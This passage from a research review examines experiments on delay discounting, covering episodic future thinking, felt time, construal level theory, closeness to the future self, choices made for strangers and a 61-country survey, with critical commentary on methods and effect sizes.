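Imagining unpleasant events could make people either more or less patient. Someone who pictures a bleak future may see little point in saving for it, while someone who pictures a traffic accident may want money in reserve. Two research teams reported in 2013 and 2018 that imagining unpleasant events made people less patient, but both studies had only about 30 people per group.

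Bulley and colleagues (2019), in *Cuing both positive and negative episodic foresight*, ran an experiment with 297 people. Those who imagined positive future events (d = 0.63) or negative ones (d = 0.45) were more patient than a control group who imagined neutral scenes with no time attached, such as leaning on a table. Both experimental groups therefore differed from the control group in two ways, because their scenes were emotional and set in the future.

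Ballance and colleagues separated these differences by having the neutral group imagine future events too, such as attending a meeting at work. They randomly assigned 604 students to imagine positive, neutral or negative events and analysed the answers of 572. Everyone made the same 27 choices twice, first without imagining anything and then with the events. The table shows how often they chose the later reward.

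| Events | Before imagining | While imagining |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 52% | 63% |
| Neutral | 52% | 56% |
| Negative | 53% | 60% |

All three groups became more patient, and Ballance and colleagues conclude that imagining any kind of future event helps. But no group repeated the choices without imagining events, so practice could explain some of the increase. Ballance and colleagues cite studies in which discounting did not change when people repeated the task, but other researchers cite studies in which it fell.

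Practice can't explain the differences between the groups. Positive events increased patience by about 7 percentage points more than neutral ones, or about a third of the standard deviation between people. This difference remained when Ballance and colleagues accounted for how vivid and relevant the events were. Negative events didn't clearly increase patience more than neutral ones, although Ballance and colleagues had predicted that they would. The experiment supports Bulley and colleagues' finding that negative events don't make people impatient, but gives little support to the idea that negative emotion itself increases patience.

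Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues (2019), in *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking*, tested each person with all three kinds of event. The 55 people in the analysis discounted less with every kind of event than in a session with no events. The session with no events always came first, so practice could again explain the difference.

The average of −0.18 for negative events in the meta-analysis is too imprecise to contradict these results. It comes from very few studies, and its standard error implies an interval from roughly −0.9 to 0.5, which includes the effect that Bulley and colleagues found.

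Pleasant events therefore seem to work best, while unpleasant ones probably have a smaller effect that may depend on the event. Stories about losing a job make people less patient, but the hardship in them has already begun, so money would be useful now. An accident that might happen in two months gives people a reason to have money later.

### Future events and memories

People imagine a future holiday by recombining details from holidays they remember. If imagining one makes them more patient because they picture a pleasant scene, or because it distracts them from the present, recalling a past holiday should have the same effect.

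Karolina Lempert and colleagues found this in two experiments, with effect sizes (d) of 0.40 and 0.29. Ciaramelli and colleagues, in *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, also found that people who recalled vivid memories discounted less than people who paid attention to the present, though they had not planned this analysis in advance.

In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with students in New Zealand to test whether recalling memories affects patience. The first closely followed Lempert and colleagues' procedure. Students wrote about ten pleasant memories and returned three days later to make choices after either recalling a memory or relaxing. They were slightly more patient after recalling memories than after relaxing, as measured by the area under the discount curve (p = 0.042), but the difference in the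 hyperbolic discount rate was not significant (p = 0.138).

Duff and colleagues also report that the difference in discount rates was not significant when they used logarithms (p = 0.134) but was borderline when they used natural logarithms (p = 0.050). Changing the base of a logarithm multiplies every value by the same number, which can't affect this test, so either at least one of the figures is wrong or the analyses must have differed in some other way. In either case, the evidence from the first experiment is weak.

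In the second experiment, 68 students recalled specific events ("a time I went to a museum"), recalled general ones ("the times I went to a museum") or counted in their heads. Neither kind of memory made them significantly more patient than counting did. Specific memories led to more patience than general ones only among students who recalled the specific memories last.

In the third experiment, 87 students each made choices between up to NZ$1,000 now and NZ$1,000 later under several conditions. In one they imagined future events, in another they recalled past events, and in a third they thought about things a person could buy with NZ$1,000 in the future. They also made choices with no instructions at the start and end of the experiment. Students were clearly more patient when they imagined future events than when they recalled past ones or thought about purchases. When they recalled past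 events, their patience was within 0.2 standard deviations of its level at the start.

Practice may have contributed to the difference between the future events and the first set of choices. Students were also somewhat more patient in the final set, and the difference between that set and the future events was not significant after correction for the number of tests. But practice can't easily explain why students were more patient with future events than with memories or purchases, because the order of these three conditions was random.

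The students' answers were also less regular when they imagined future events. A reward's value normally falls as the delay grows, but 39% of the students broke this pattern when imagining future events after following it in the first set of choices. Only 15% did so with memories. Duff and colleagues think the events themselves caused this. For example, a student looking forward to a holiday in seven months, with nothing planned for next month, may find a reward in seven months more appealing than one next month. Because a single discount rate described such choices poorly, Duff and colleagues didn't use one in their analysis of this experiment.

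Comparing people who imagine the future with a control group that recalls the recent past may exaggerate the benefit of imagining. Rung and Madden (2019), in *Demand characteristics in episodic future thinking II*, found that people who described events from the recent past then thought less far ahead, which might also make them less patient. In Duff and colleagues' third experiment, however, recalling past events barely changed patience. Some of those events were up to a year old, so this doesn't rule out an effect of recalling very recent ones.

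### Detailed scenes and general knowledge

In the meta-analysis, imagining specific future events increased patience more than thinking about the future in general terms, with an effect of 0.55. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from just any thought about the future. In Duff and colleagues' third experiment, students mostly pictured objects when they thought about purchases and whole scenes when they imagined future or past events. Only the future scenes increased patience, so a scene seems to need both detail and a future setting to have this effect.

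General thoughts about the future sometimes reduce discounting too. Duff and colleagues took their purchase task from an earlier study in which it had done so. They suggest that such thoughts can help if they are concrete, personally relevant and about money. Thinking about the benefits of quitting smoking, or about one's ideal future self, didn't reduce discounting in the studies they reviewed.

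Damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, can leave people unable to form new memories or imagine detailed future events. Rösch and colleagues report that people with this kind of amnesia still discount future rewards about as much as anyone else, so ordinary patience doesn't seem to depend on picturing the future.

Rösch and colleagues also cite evidence that cues for future events don't make people with amnesia more patient, which is what we would expect if the cues work through detailed imagination. But they cite another study in which people with amnesia did become more patient by thinking about the future in a more factual way, so imagining a scene may be only one way to increase patience. Studies of amnesia are very small. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, for example, compared six people with amnesia to 20 controls.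 People with brain damage may also differ from controls in other ways.

### Does vividness help?

In the meta-analysis, effects were larger in studies where participants imagined future events more vividly relative to the control task. Each one-standard-deviation increase in vividness was associated with a 0.18 increase in the effect. Only 31% of the articles reported the necessary ratings, and all of those studies used positive events. The pattern across studies may not hold for individuals. For example, laboratories that get vivid descriptions from their participants may also give clearer instructions for the choices.

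Ballance and colleagues found that students who reported more vivid scenes tended to become more patient when the events were positive or neutral, though the relationship was weak (rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.21). There was almost no relationship for negative events (−0.01). Even for positive events, vividness may not have caused the increase in patience, because people may picture an event more vividly when they expect it to happen or care more about it.

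Being good at visualising doesn't seem to make people patient in general. In 2017 Trishala Parthasarathi and colleagues measured visualisation ability and delay discounting in 154 people, and the better visualisers discounted more. They also gave some participants four weeks of training in either visualisation or relaxation. The visualisation training didn't reduce discounting and, if anything, slightly increased it.

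Both results can be right. A good visualiser can picture what $50 would buy tonight as easily as what $80 would buy next year. Children who imagined the taste of a marshmallow in front of them found it harder to wait. Most experiments on episodic future thinking use cues that prompt people to imagine the future, whereas being good at visualising doesn't in itself direct people's imagination there. How vivid the future event is compared with the immediate reward may therefore matter more than the vividness of either one alone, but few experiments measure both.

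A vivid thought also isn't enough to change people's choices if it isn't about the future. In Duff and colleagues' third experiment, ratings of how vivid, exciting and positive the thoughts were could not explain why imagining future events changed people's choices and recalling memories didn't.

Virtual reality could help by giving everyone the same picture. Brown and Stein describe an experiment in which undergraduates who wanted to lose weight saw avatars in a virtual fitting room. Those who saw thinner avatars discounted less and ate less ice cream than those who saw avatars at their present weight. But the two groups saw different futures, so the experiment didn't test vividness. Researchers could test vividness by randomly assigning people to see the same future scene in either rich or poor detail.

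### Why would a concert make money worth waiting for?

The most common explanation is that imagining the future lets people feel some of a later reward's value now, as people savour a coming pleasure in Loewenstein's model of anticipation. This fits the evidence, since imagining events related to the later reward had a larger effect (0.71) than imagining other events (0.39). The difference remained when Rösch and colleagues accounted for the other features that mattered.

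But the effect of imagining unrelated events is harder to explain this way. Someone who pictures a family reunion learns nothing about what an extra $16 would buy. *Time in Mind* (Kinley, 2023) turned the common explanation into a mathematical model and tested it in several experiments, but key predictions failed. Kinley proposes instead that imagined scenes simulate concrete rewards but only symbolize more abstract ones. For example, picturing a graduation might remind a student that they value education, which would then motivate them to wait.

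Imagining a future event may instead make the payment date feel closer or more real. If so, it should help most when the event and the payment happen at about the same time. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) tested this with 160 people in *Mix and Match* and found that cues reduced discounting whether or not their timing matched the payments. That favours a more general shift of attention towards the future, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for matching cues.

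The topic of the event seems to matter less than its timing and emotional tone. *What's in a cue?* (2025) examined 14 features of the events that people with overweight or obesity described, and only food significantly changed the effect. People who imagined future events discounted less if more of their events involved food, while the control group showed the opposite pattern. With 14 features tested, though, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

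### Do participants guess the purpose?

Demand characteristics are a particular concern here because the cue reminds participants of a happy future just as they decide whether to wait for money. In Rung and Madden's first experiment, imagining the future reduced discounting only when the cues appeared during the choices. People may need to have the event in mind as they choose, but the same result would occur if the cues hinted at what the researchers expected.

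Rung and Madden's second experiment tried to separate these explanations with two kinds of cue. One prompted people to imagine the event. The other drew attention to the fact that the event and the payment had the same delay, which should have made the study's purpose easier to guess. Only the prompts to imagine reduced discounting, and Rung and Madden conclude that the results don't support the demand explanation. Their argument works only if the second kind of cue made the purpose more obvious to participants than the first did, since a prompt to imagine a happy future can also hint at what the study is testing.

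Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants in each study could have guessed its purpose. The average effect was 0.53 where guessing was hardest, 0.20 in the middle group and 0.38 where it was easiest. If hints about the purpose caused the effect, it should have been largest where guessing was easiest, so these results are evidence against demand as the main cause. However, they rely on the raters' judgement, and the three sets of studies may also have differed in other ways. For example, studies that compared separate groups of people tended to find larger effects (0.51) than those that tested each person in both conditions (0.32).

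Some researchers ask participants what they think the study is testing. Duff and colleagues report that only 15% of students correctly predicted that future events alone would increase patience, but another 13% expected both future events and memories to do so. In total, 28% therefore expected imagining the future to increase patience. A further 22% realised that the study was about how the cues affected choices, but didn't say in which direction. Rösch and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who imagined the future were better at guessing its purpose, but accounting for this didn't change the result.

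Other tasks show that the effect is fairly specific to waiting. In *Is It Time?*, Mok found that personal cues changed choices about delayed money but not choices between certain and uncertain money. Bulley and colleagues found no effect on risk-taking in a game. In *Effects of Episodic Future Thinking on Delay and Effort Discounting*, Peck and Madden found that episodic future thinking clearly reduced delay discounting but did not significantly affect willingness to work for a larger reward. So participants were not simply choosing the larger amount every time. However, participants who wanted to please the experimenter might also change only their choices about waiting, because they couldn't tell from a cue about the future what was expected of them in tasks about gambling or effort.

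A better test would change what participants think the researcher expects. Researchers could randomly assign people to imagine future events or recall past ones, then tell half of each group that such thoughts make people more patient and the other half that they make people less patient. If the effect comes from a wish to please the researcher, it should reverse among people told that such thoughts reduce patience. If imagining the future has its own effect, people who do so should be more patient than those who recall the past, whatever they are told. Detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect would take about 1,400 people.

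Researchers could also offer participants a choice that doesn't seem to be part of the experiment, such as taking their fee that day or a larger one a month later. If those who had imagined the future were more willing to wait, demand would be an unlikely explanation. If they were not, the result would be hard to interpret, because the effect may disappear when no cue is present.

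## Psychological distance experiments

Imagining a future event may make a later payment feel closer. A payment due in a year can seem remote because the year feels long, the payment seems vague, or the person who will receive it seems like somebody else. Researchers call all of these psychological distance, which is how remote something feels from oneself, here and now, in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. Keeping the three reasons separate helps because they sometimes lead to opposite predictions.

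### How long a wait feels

Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, asked people how long various future periods felt. Participants marked each period on a 180-millimetre line from "very short" to "very long" (Kim, 2010, *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers' Time-Related Decisions*). Felt length grew more slowly than calendar time. Discount rates calculated from calendar time fell as the wait grew, the usual hyperbolic pattern, but rates calculated from felt time stayed roughly constant over most of the range.

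The line itself may have caused some of this, because someone who marks one long period near the right-hand end has little room for a longer one. Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, therefore used a line without a fixed end. They had 66 students stretch a bar on a screen, as far as they liked, to show how long each of 12 periods felt. The periods ran from three months to three years, and the best-fitting curve was

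T = 1.05 × D^0.72

Here D is the delay in months and T is the felt delay. On this curve, compared with three months, a year feels about 2.7 times as long and three years feels about six times as long.

Suppose a woman feels time this way and discounts at a constant 5% per felt month. The table shows what $100 after each wait is worth to her today, and the annual discount rate a researcher would calculate by applying the exponential formula to the calendar delay.

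| Calendar wait | Felt wait | Value today of $100 | Calculated annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 months | $89 | 46% |
| 1 year | 6.3 months | $73 | 31% |
| 3 years | 13.9 months | $50 | 23% |

Her discount rate seems to fall by half, although it stays constant over felt time. She also seems inconsistent, because she would take $100 today over $110 in three months, but $110 in 15 months over $100 in a year. Her choice changes because the three-month wait feels like 2.3 months when it starts today, but only 1.1 when it starts in a year.

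After judging the periods, the students said how much they would want later instead of a $75 gift certificate today. Their average annual discount rate fell from 119% for a three-month wait to 41% for a three-year wait when calculated with calendar time, but only from 75% to 53% when calculated with felt time. Felt time therefore explains much of the hyperbolic pattern but not all of it. The students always judged the periods first, which may have made them think about time more than they otherwise would.

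The amount of curvature also depends on how people answer. Kim found more curvature when people marked a line of fixed length than when the line had no limit, and none when they gave numbers. Kim explains the last result by suggesting that people are also less sensitive to differences between large numbers, so the curve for numbers cancels out the curve for time. But most questions about delayed money state the wait as a number, and it is hard to know which curve people apply to them.

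Experiments that change how long a delay feels give better evidence that this feeling affects patience. Kim, Zauberman and Bettman (2012) did this by varying spatial distance, for example by having people think about places near or far away. People who considered a longer distance judged the same future period to be longer and were less patient about money, even though the distance did not affect the money's value. Sexual images seem to work similarly, making all future periods feel longer without changing the curvature.

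Felt time might also help explain the gain-loss asymmetry and the magnitude effect, which framing researchers usually attribute to the value of money. Bilgin and LeBoeuf reported in 2010 that a wait feels shorter before a loss than before a gain, and others have found that it feels shorter before a large reward than before a small one. Either difference would make people discount the loss or the large reward less. Bröder and Krauß found that a wait also feels slightly shorter when it is described by a date rather than as a delay.

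The felt-time account predicts changes of mind that people may not make. It implies that the woman in the example, who plans to wait for the $110, will want the $100 once it becomes available. *Four days later in Cincinnati* reports longitudinal tests in which people chose again as time passed. Participants were no more likely to shift towards the sooner reward than towards the later one.

Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross-Period Impatience*, found that people's discount rates changed reliably only when the researchers moved both options far into the future, such as by months. They propose that people divide the future into financial periods and are less patient when waiting means crossing from one period into another. Someone who budgets by the month might resist delaying a payment from this month to next, but see little difference between two payments that both fall sometime next year.

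### How much attention people pay to time

Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, argue that people give too little weight to differences in delay, and that small changes in the task can alter this. They use the formula

V = A·e^(−(aD)^b)

V is the present value, A is the later amount and D is the delay. a measures impatience, and b measures sensitivity to time. When b is 1, discounting is exponential. When b is close to 0, a person distinguishes now from later but hardly cares how much later.

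In four experiments, Ebert and Prelec tried to change b. In the first, 309 people said what an $80 prize would be worth to them today if it arrived after a delay. Some considered one delay, while others considered five, from a day to a year. In the second, 100 students rated restaurant certificates either in one minute or with no time limit. The last two experiments used gift certificates for an online shop. In the third, Ebert and Prelec told some of the 121 students to weigh arrival times consistently. In the fourth, they showed some of the 218 students each delay as a row of slashes, one for every two weeks.

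| What changed | b with less attention to time | b with more attention to time |
|---|---|---|
| One delay or five | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One minute or no limit | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| No instruction or an instruction about time | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Delay in words or as slashes | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Greater sensitivity to time makes people more patient about short delays and less patient about long ones. If a is 0.5 a year and b is 0.35, $100 is worth $72 today if it arrives in a month and $17 if it arrives in ten years. If b is 0.57, meaning greater sensitivity, the values are $85 and $8. Two researchers who used the same manipulation could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one asked about short delays and the other about long ones.

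All four experiments showed this crossover, though the evidence from each was moderate, with p values between 0.02 and 0.05. Ebert and Prelec left out people who preferred to receive rewards later, but including them gave similar results. The formula also doesn't fit perfectly. If only b changes, the two curves should cross where a reward has lost 63% of its value. In the first experiment they crossed within a year, when the prize still seemed worth well over half its value, so something besides b probably changed too.

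Similar instructions and slashes for the money did not significantly change how much people valued larger certificates. This supports the idea that people attend to money without prompting but need a reason to think about the length of a wait. It could also explain why delay hardly mattered in Loewenstein's restaurant experiment, in which each student considered only one date.

### Abstract and concrete thinking

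Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, concerns how people represent an event rather than how far off it feels. According to the theory, distance of any kind leads people to think more about an event's general purpose and less about its details. For example, someone moving house next year may think of "starting a new life", while someone moving tomorrow thinks of boxes and van keys.

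Liberman and Trope found that people give more weight to desirability when an event is distant and to feasibility when it is near, as Lynch and Zauberman (2007) explain. For example, a student may sign up for a fascinating 8 a.m. lecture next term, but skip the same lecture tomorrow because of the hour. In a choice between $100 now and $150 in a year, the extra $50 makes the later reward desirable, while the wait makes it inconvenient. Abstract thinking, which emphasizes desirability, should therefore draw people towards the $150.

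Researchers can encourage abstract thinking with an unrelated task. Freitas, Gollwitzer and Trope, in *The influence of abstract and concrete mindsets*, describe people in an abstract mindset as considering the purpose of an activity, and people in a concrete mindset as considering the process. For example, a person might explain why or how they exercise. In five studies reported in *Unstuck from the concrete*, Malkoc, Zauberman and Bettman (2010) found that such a mindset carries over from one decision to the next, even when the decisions are unrelated, and that people in an abstract mindset showed less present bias.

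Malkoc and colleagues also found that people are normally in a concrete mindset. Encouraging abstract thinking made no difference when the choice about time was already abstract. The theory's prediction can therefore be more specific, with abstract thinking increasing patience most when people would otherwise dwell on details.

Present bias isn't the same as impatience, though. People can lose their present bias by becoming more patient about the present or less patient about the future. Ebert and Prelec's experiments show that a manipulation can do both.

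In an ordinary choice, the sooner reward is close and concrete while the later one is remote and abstract, which may give the sooner one an advantage. This advantage should shrink if both rewards are remote in some other way. Hyunji Kim, Simone Schnall and Mathew White tested this in 2013 by varying who would receive the rewards, and people discounted the later reward less when the recipient was socially more distant. The result fits the theory, but people may also choose differently for strangers because they care less about the outcome.

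### How well does construal level theory hold up?

In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled more than 200 experiments on construal level theory and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed this evidence with methods that correct for publication bias, and concluded that the earlier analysis had substantially overestimated both the size of the effects and the strength of the evidence.

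This most directly weakens the claim that people represent a later reward more abstractly because it is later. If distance hardly changes how people think, a difference in abstraction can't explain much of ordinary discounting. It does less to weaken the claim that abstract thinking raises patience, because an experimenter can make people think abstractly without using distance.

However, mindset experiments use priming tasks, and many priming effects have disappeared in larger studies. The five studies by Malkoc and colleagues show that the effect can recur, but because they all come from one team, they don't show that others can reproduce it. Until someone repeats the studies with a large sample and a preregistered plan, the effect is better treated as promising than established.

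The experiments on felt time don't depend on construal level theory, and some of them conflict with it. The theory implies that distance in space should make people more patient, because it makes them think abstractly. Kim, Zauberman and Bettman found that it made people less patient, because the wait felt longer. Both effects could be real and work against each other. The result would then depend on whether the distant place made people think about purposes or about time.

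### Closeness to the future self

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the connections between a person's present and future selves, such as shared memories, intentions and character. These connections weaken over time, so a young man who expects to have different values at 60 may care less about his 60-year-old self, much as he cares less about a stranger than about himself.

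*On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2011) tested whether feeling less connected to their future selves makes people impatient. In one experiment, some graduating students read that a person's core identity changes a great deal around graduation, and others read that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were more inclined to take a smaller reward sooner. Because the students were assigned their passages at random, a tendency for naturally patient people to feel closer to their future selves can't explain the difference.

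However, a passage about change can affect more than closeness. A student who expects a different life after graduation may also expect different tastes, a higher income or a move to another city, and each is a sensible reason to want a gift certificate now. An experiment would separate these explanations if students read that their values would change but their tastes and income would stay the same.

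Evidence is mixed on whether people who already feel closer to their future selves discount less. Shane Frederick found that people's ratings of how similar they were to their future selves were unrelated to their discount rates. But in 2009, Hal Hershfield and colleagues found that people who felt more similar to themselves ten years in the future discounted less and had accumulated more assets. Causation could run either way, since people with savings have good reason to expect a stable life and so to feel similar to their future selves.

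In 2011 Hershfield and colleagues used images to try to make students feel closer to their future selves. The students wore virtual reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror, where they saw either their present face or a version that software had aged to about retirement age. They then imagined receiving $1,000 unexpectedly and divided it among four uses, including a retirement fund. Those who had seen their older face put an average of $172 into the fund, compared with $80 for the others.

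Any old face might remind people of retirement, so in another experiment the researchers showed some participants their own aged face and others somebody else's. Seeing their own face led people to favour the future more. This makes a reminder of old age an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out demand characteristics. A student who sees their own aged face and is then asked about retirement can easily guess what answer the experimenter hopes for. The $1,000 was also hypothetical. Later researchers have used aged portraits in real savings campaigns.

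### Choosing for a future self or a stranger

If a future self resembles a stranger, people should treat the two alike. Emily Pronin, Christopher Olivola and Kathleen Kennedy tested this in 2008. In one experiment, students committed their future selves, or another student, to drinking more than twice as much of a disgusting liquid for research as they would drink themselves that day. In a second experiment, students offered 27 minutes of their own time to tutor fellow students that term, 85 minutes of their own time in a later term and 120 minutes of other students' time.

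Pronin and colleagues found the same pattern with money. Students were more likely to take a smaller sum immediately, rather than wait, when choosing for their present selves than when choosing for a future self or another person. The researchers suggest that people pay much more attention to their own present feelings than to those of a future self or a stranger.

This seems to contradict Bartels and Urminsky, who found that people became less patient when their future self felt like somebody else, but the recipients differ. In their experiment, the sooner reward went to the present self and only the later one went to a more distant self, so distance made waiting less attractive. When people choose for a stranger, both rewards go to the stranger, so distance favors neither, and people may simply look at which is larger.

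Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether people are more patient when choosing for others. Chen and He reported in 2014 that people chose the later reward 24% of the time for themselves and 43% of the time for others. But in a 2019 experiment, people who were especially concerned with avoiding losses chose it 72% of the time for themselves and 49% of the time for a stranger. In both studies, the share choosing the later reward was closer to 50% when people chose for someone else, and 50% is the share expected if people chose at random.

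In 2026, researchers in China tested this possibility by tracking the eye movements of 100 students. Each student made the same 80 choices twice, once for themselves and once for an anonymous stranger, in random order. Two students received real payments based on one choice from each set, so most choices had no consequences. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | For oneself | For a stranger |
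|---|---|---|
| Chose the later reward | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| Choices that didn't fit the person's own discount rate | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Information inspected | 72.6% | 71.0% |
| Index of systematic search | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Students also spent less time looking at the options when choosing for the stranger, about 1.4 seconds compared with 1.6. They appear to have cared less, searched less carefully and answered less consistently.

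The researchers estimate that greater randomness accounts for about two-thirds of the extra patience. That estimate is open to question because they inferred both the randomness and the patience from the same choices. A rough calculation suggests a smaller share. For chance alone to raise the later reward from 28% to 37% of choices, students would have had to decide about 42% of their answers by tossing a coin. This would have raised the share of inconsistent choices to about 30%, but it rose only to 19%. Fitting a separate discount rate to each set of choices hides some randomness, so randomness could account for somewhat more of the extra patience than this calculation implies. The differences in search accounted for less than a tenth of the effect.

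A better test would use later rewards so generous that most people choose them for themselves. People should then choose the later reward even more often for a stranger if distance from the outcome raises patience, and less often if distance only makes them careless.

How much people discount for others also depends on how they understand the task. When 63 people answered from someone else's point of view instead of choosing on that person's behalf, they discounted more for others than for themselves, and most for people less close to them. They may have been predicting that others are impatient. In *Other People's Money* by Vlaev et al., people chose for others who were also choosing for them. They too were less patient with the other person's money than with their own, especially when their choices for that person were more uncertain.

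### Can both concrete and abstract thinking raise patience?

Imagining a concrete future event usually makes people more patient, but thinking abstractly is also supposed to. *Beyond impulse control* (Kapetaniou and Soutschek, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these claims. If the sooner reward has an advantage because it is more concrete, then making it less concrete or making the later reward less abstract would reduce that advantage.

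An abstract mindset may make both rewards seem more abstract, but it can change the sooner one more because the later one is already fairly abstract. Imagining a future event adds detail only to the future. Kapetaniou and Soutschek suggest that explicit-zero wording also works on the sooner reward. They cite brain scans in which areas that respond to reward reacted less to immediate money when people saw the zeros. The table shows which reward each manipulation probably changes.

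| Manipulation | Sooner reward | Later reward | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making time feel longer | Little change | Feels further away | Less patience |
| Drawing attention to time | Little change | Depends more on the exact delay | More patience over short waits, less over long ones |
| Abstract mindset | Becomes less concrete | Already abstract | Less present bias |
| Imagining a future event | Little change | Becomes more concrete | More patience |
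| Aged portrait or stable identity | Little change | Goes to someone who feels closer | More patience |
| Choosing for a stranger | Goes to the stranger | Goes to the stranger | Often more patience, with less consistent choices |

The table is partly guesswork, because most of these experiments measured only the final choice. People who become more willing to wait may value the later reward more, the sooner reward less, or both. It would help to have them value each reward separately, for example by saying how many hours they would work for $100 today and for $150 in a year.

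The reconciliation also has a gap. Construal level theory holds that concrete thinking draws attention to inconveniences such as a wait. If picturing a concert in detail puts a person in a concrete mindset that carries over to the choice about money, it should make them less patient. In experiments on episodic future thinking, picturing the future made people more patient. Either the mindset doesn't carry over, or something else about picturing the future, such as the pleasure of it, outweighs the mindset's effect.

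Which reward people picture may also matter. Children in the marshmallow experiments gave up waiting sooner when they thought about the taste of the treats within reach than when they pictured those treats as clouds or logs.

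## Cross-country surveys and research reviews

Most experiments on patience test students or online volunteers in one country. For *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries the same set of questions.

Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in 12 months and, if they still refused to wait, $750. Those who chose to wait were offered $510 and then $505. In other countries, the amounts were also about a tenth of an average household's monthly income. Everyone then answered the same questions about payments instead of gains, and about gains ten times as large.

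The first answers set the amounts for the remaining questions. For example, someone who turned down $550 but accepted $600 would later choose between $500 in 12 months and $600 in 24 months, which tests for present bias. They would also choose between $500 now and $700 in 24 months, which tests for subadditivity, or discounting more over two separate years than over the same two years taken together. The table shows how many people displayed each pattern.

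| Pattern | All participants | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss asymmetry | 39% | 25% (Uruguay) | 67% (Lebanon) |
| Delay-speedup asymmetry | 29% | 9% (Uruguay) | 50% (Slovakia) |
| Magnitude effect | 20% | 9% (Lebanon, Singapore) | 36% (Montenegro) |
| Present bias | 15% | 1% (Uruguay) | 26% (Australia, Germany, Norway) |
| Subadditivity | 9% | 3% (four countries) | 18% (Croatia) |

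These rates come from the article's supplement. The main text gives somewhat different rates, such as 14% for the magnitude effect. About 54% of people showed at least one pattern.

Countries differed less than they appear to in the table. After accounting for age, education, inflation and other factors, the country a person lived in explained about 10% of the variation in overall impatience and only 1% to 3% of the variation in each pattern. On average, two people from the same country therefore differed almost as much as two people from different countries.

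### A changed measure

Ruggeri and colleagues had planned to measure the delay-speedup asymmetry with two questions. One described the extra money as a bonus for waiting, and the other described the smaller sum as a reduction for having the money now. After collecting the answers, they decided that the two questions were redundant, so they dropped the bonus question and compared the reduction question with each person's earlier, plainly worded choices. They report that the change didn't significantly affect the outcome, but also that the planned measure was notably less sensitive.

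The 29% in the table therefore compares a speedup with a neutral wording, not with a delay. Everyone answered the plain choices first, so some people may simply have changed their minds before they reached the reduction question. If people gave much the same answer to both planned questions, the asymmetry may be weak when one person sees both wordings. Most experiments that found the asymmetry showed each person only one wording.

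### How common a pattern is, and why

People who answer carelessly can also show these patterns. Someone who tosses one coin to decide whether to take $500 now and another to decide whether to pay $500 now will choose to do both a quarter of the time, and will then seem to have a gain-loss asymmetry. A rate of 15% or 20% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people showed the opposite pattern. Cao and colleagues, for example, counted contradictions in both directions.

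Average scores are more informative, because random answers would push them all towards the same value. Ruggeri and colleagues scored each set of questions from 0 to 5, with higher scores for taking gains early and putting payments off. For gains, a score of 3 means that a person refused $550 but accepted $600. The average was 3.6 for the smaller gains, 2.9 for the larger gains and 1.5 for payments. In all 61 countries, average scores were higher for smaller gains than for larger ones (the magnitude effect) and higher for gains than for payments, as expected. Relative to the spread between people, the magnitude effect is moderate (d of about 0.45) and the difference between gains and payments is very large (about 1.3). The sets always came in the same order, which could have contributed to both differences, but order alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between gains and payments.

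The survey is strong evidence that people in many places discount gains more than losses, but it can't show why. People may have paid early because they dreaded the bill, disliked being in debt or just wanted to pay the smaller amount.

Inflation complicates the comparison between countries. If prices rise by 50% a year, $750 in a year buys only what $500 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person has no reason to accept any of the later gains and good reason to put off payments. Argentines roughly fit this pattern, scoring 4.4 for gains and 3.6 for payments. But in Lebanon, which also had high inflation, people scored 4.8 for gains and only 1.6 for payments. Inflation can explain why the Lebanese wanted money early, but not why they were willing to pay early.

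The participants were also not typical of their countries, because Ruggeri and colleagues recruited mostly online, which favoured younger and better-educated people. The money was imaginary. The researchers began with 25,877 responses and removed almost half, mainly because people failed an attention check, answered too fast or didn't finish. To find the cause of a pattern, researchers would have to vary something at random within each country, such as the order in which people list their reasons.

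### Reviews of many manipulations

*Experimental reductions of delay discounting and impulsive choice* (Rung and Madden, 2018) pooled the results of 92 articles on methods for increasing patience. Most methods worked, but the size of the effect varied. Rung and Madden consider framing and priming best suited to influencing a single decision, and think that imagining future events could become part of longer treatments. Methods based on learning had the largest and longest-lasting effects. However, the review included animal experiments, and Rung and Madden say more research is needed to find out how widely the learning methods apply.

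*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (Scholten, Scheres and colleagues, 2019) covers 151 experiments on people aged 12 or over and counts how many succeeded. Hanneke Scholten, the lead author, is not the Scholten who developed the tradeoff model with Read. The table shows the main groups.

| What the researchers changed | Experiments | Experiments that increased patience |
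|---|---|---|
| Description of the rewards | 26 | 25 |
| Description or timing of the delay | 21 | 16 |
| Imagining future events | 24 | 20 |
| Connection to the future or future self | 11 | 10 |
| Abstract or concrete thinking, or distance in space | 12 | 12 |
| Emotions | 26 | 22 |
| Training, usually over several sessions | 19 | 5 |

The 26 experiments on how rewards are described include the work on explicit zeros, interest rates, speedups and upfront losses. In three others, people discounted an imaginary sum less when somebody owed it to them than when they had won it. This suggests that people were impatient in Thaler's questions about prizes partly because the money was a windfall. In three more, people were more patient about amounts such as $11.72 than about round ones such as $11.00.

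### What 25 out of 26 can mean

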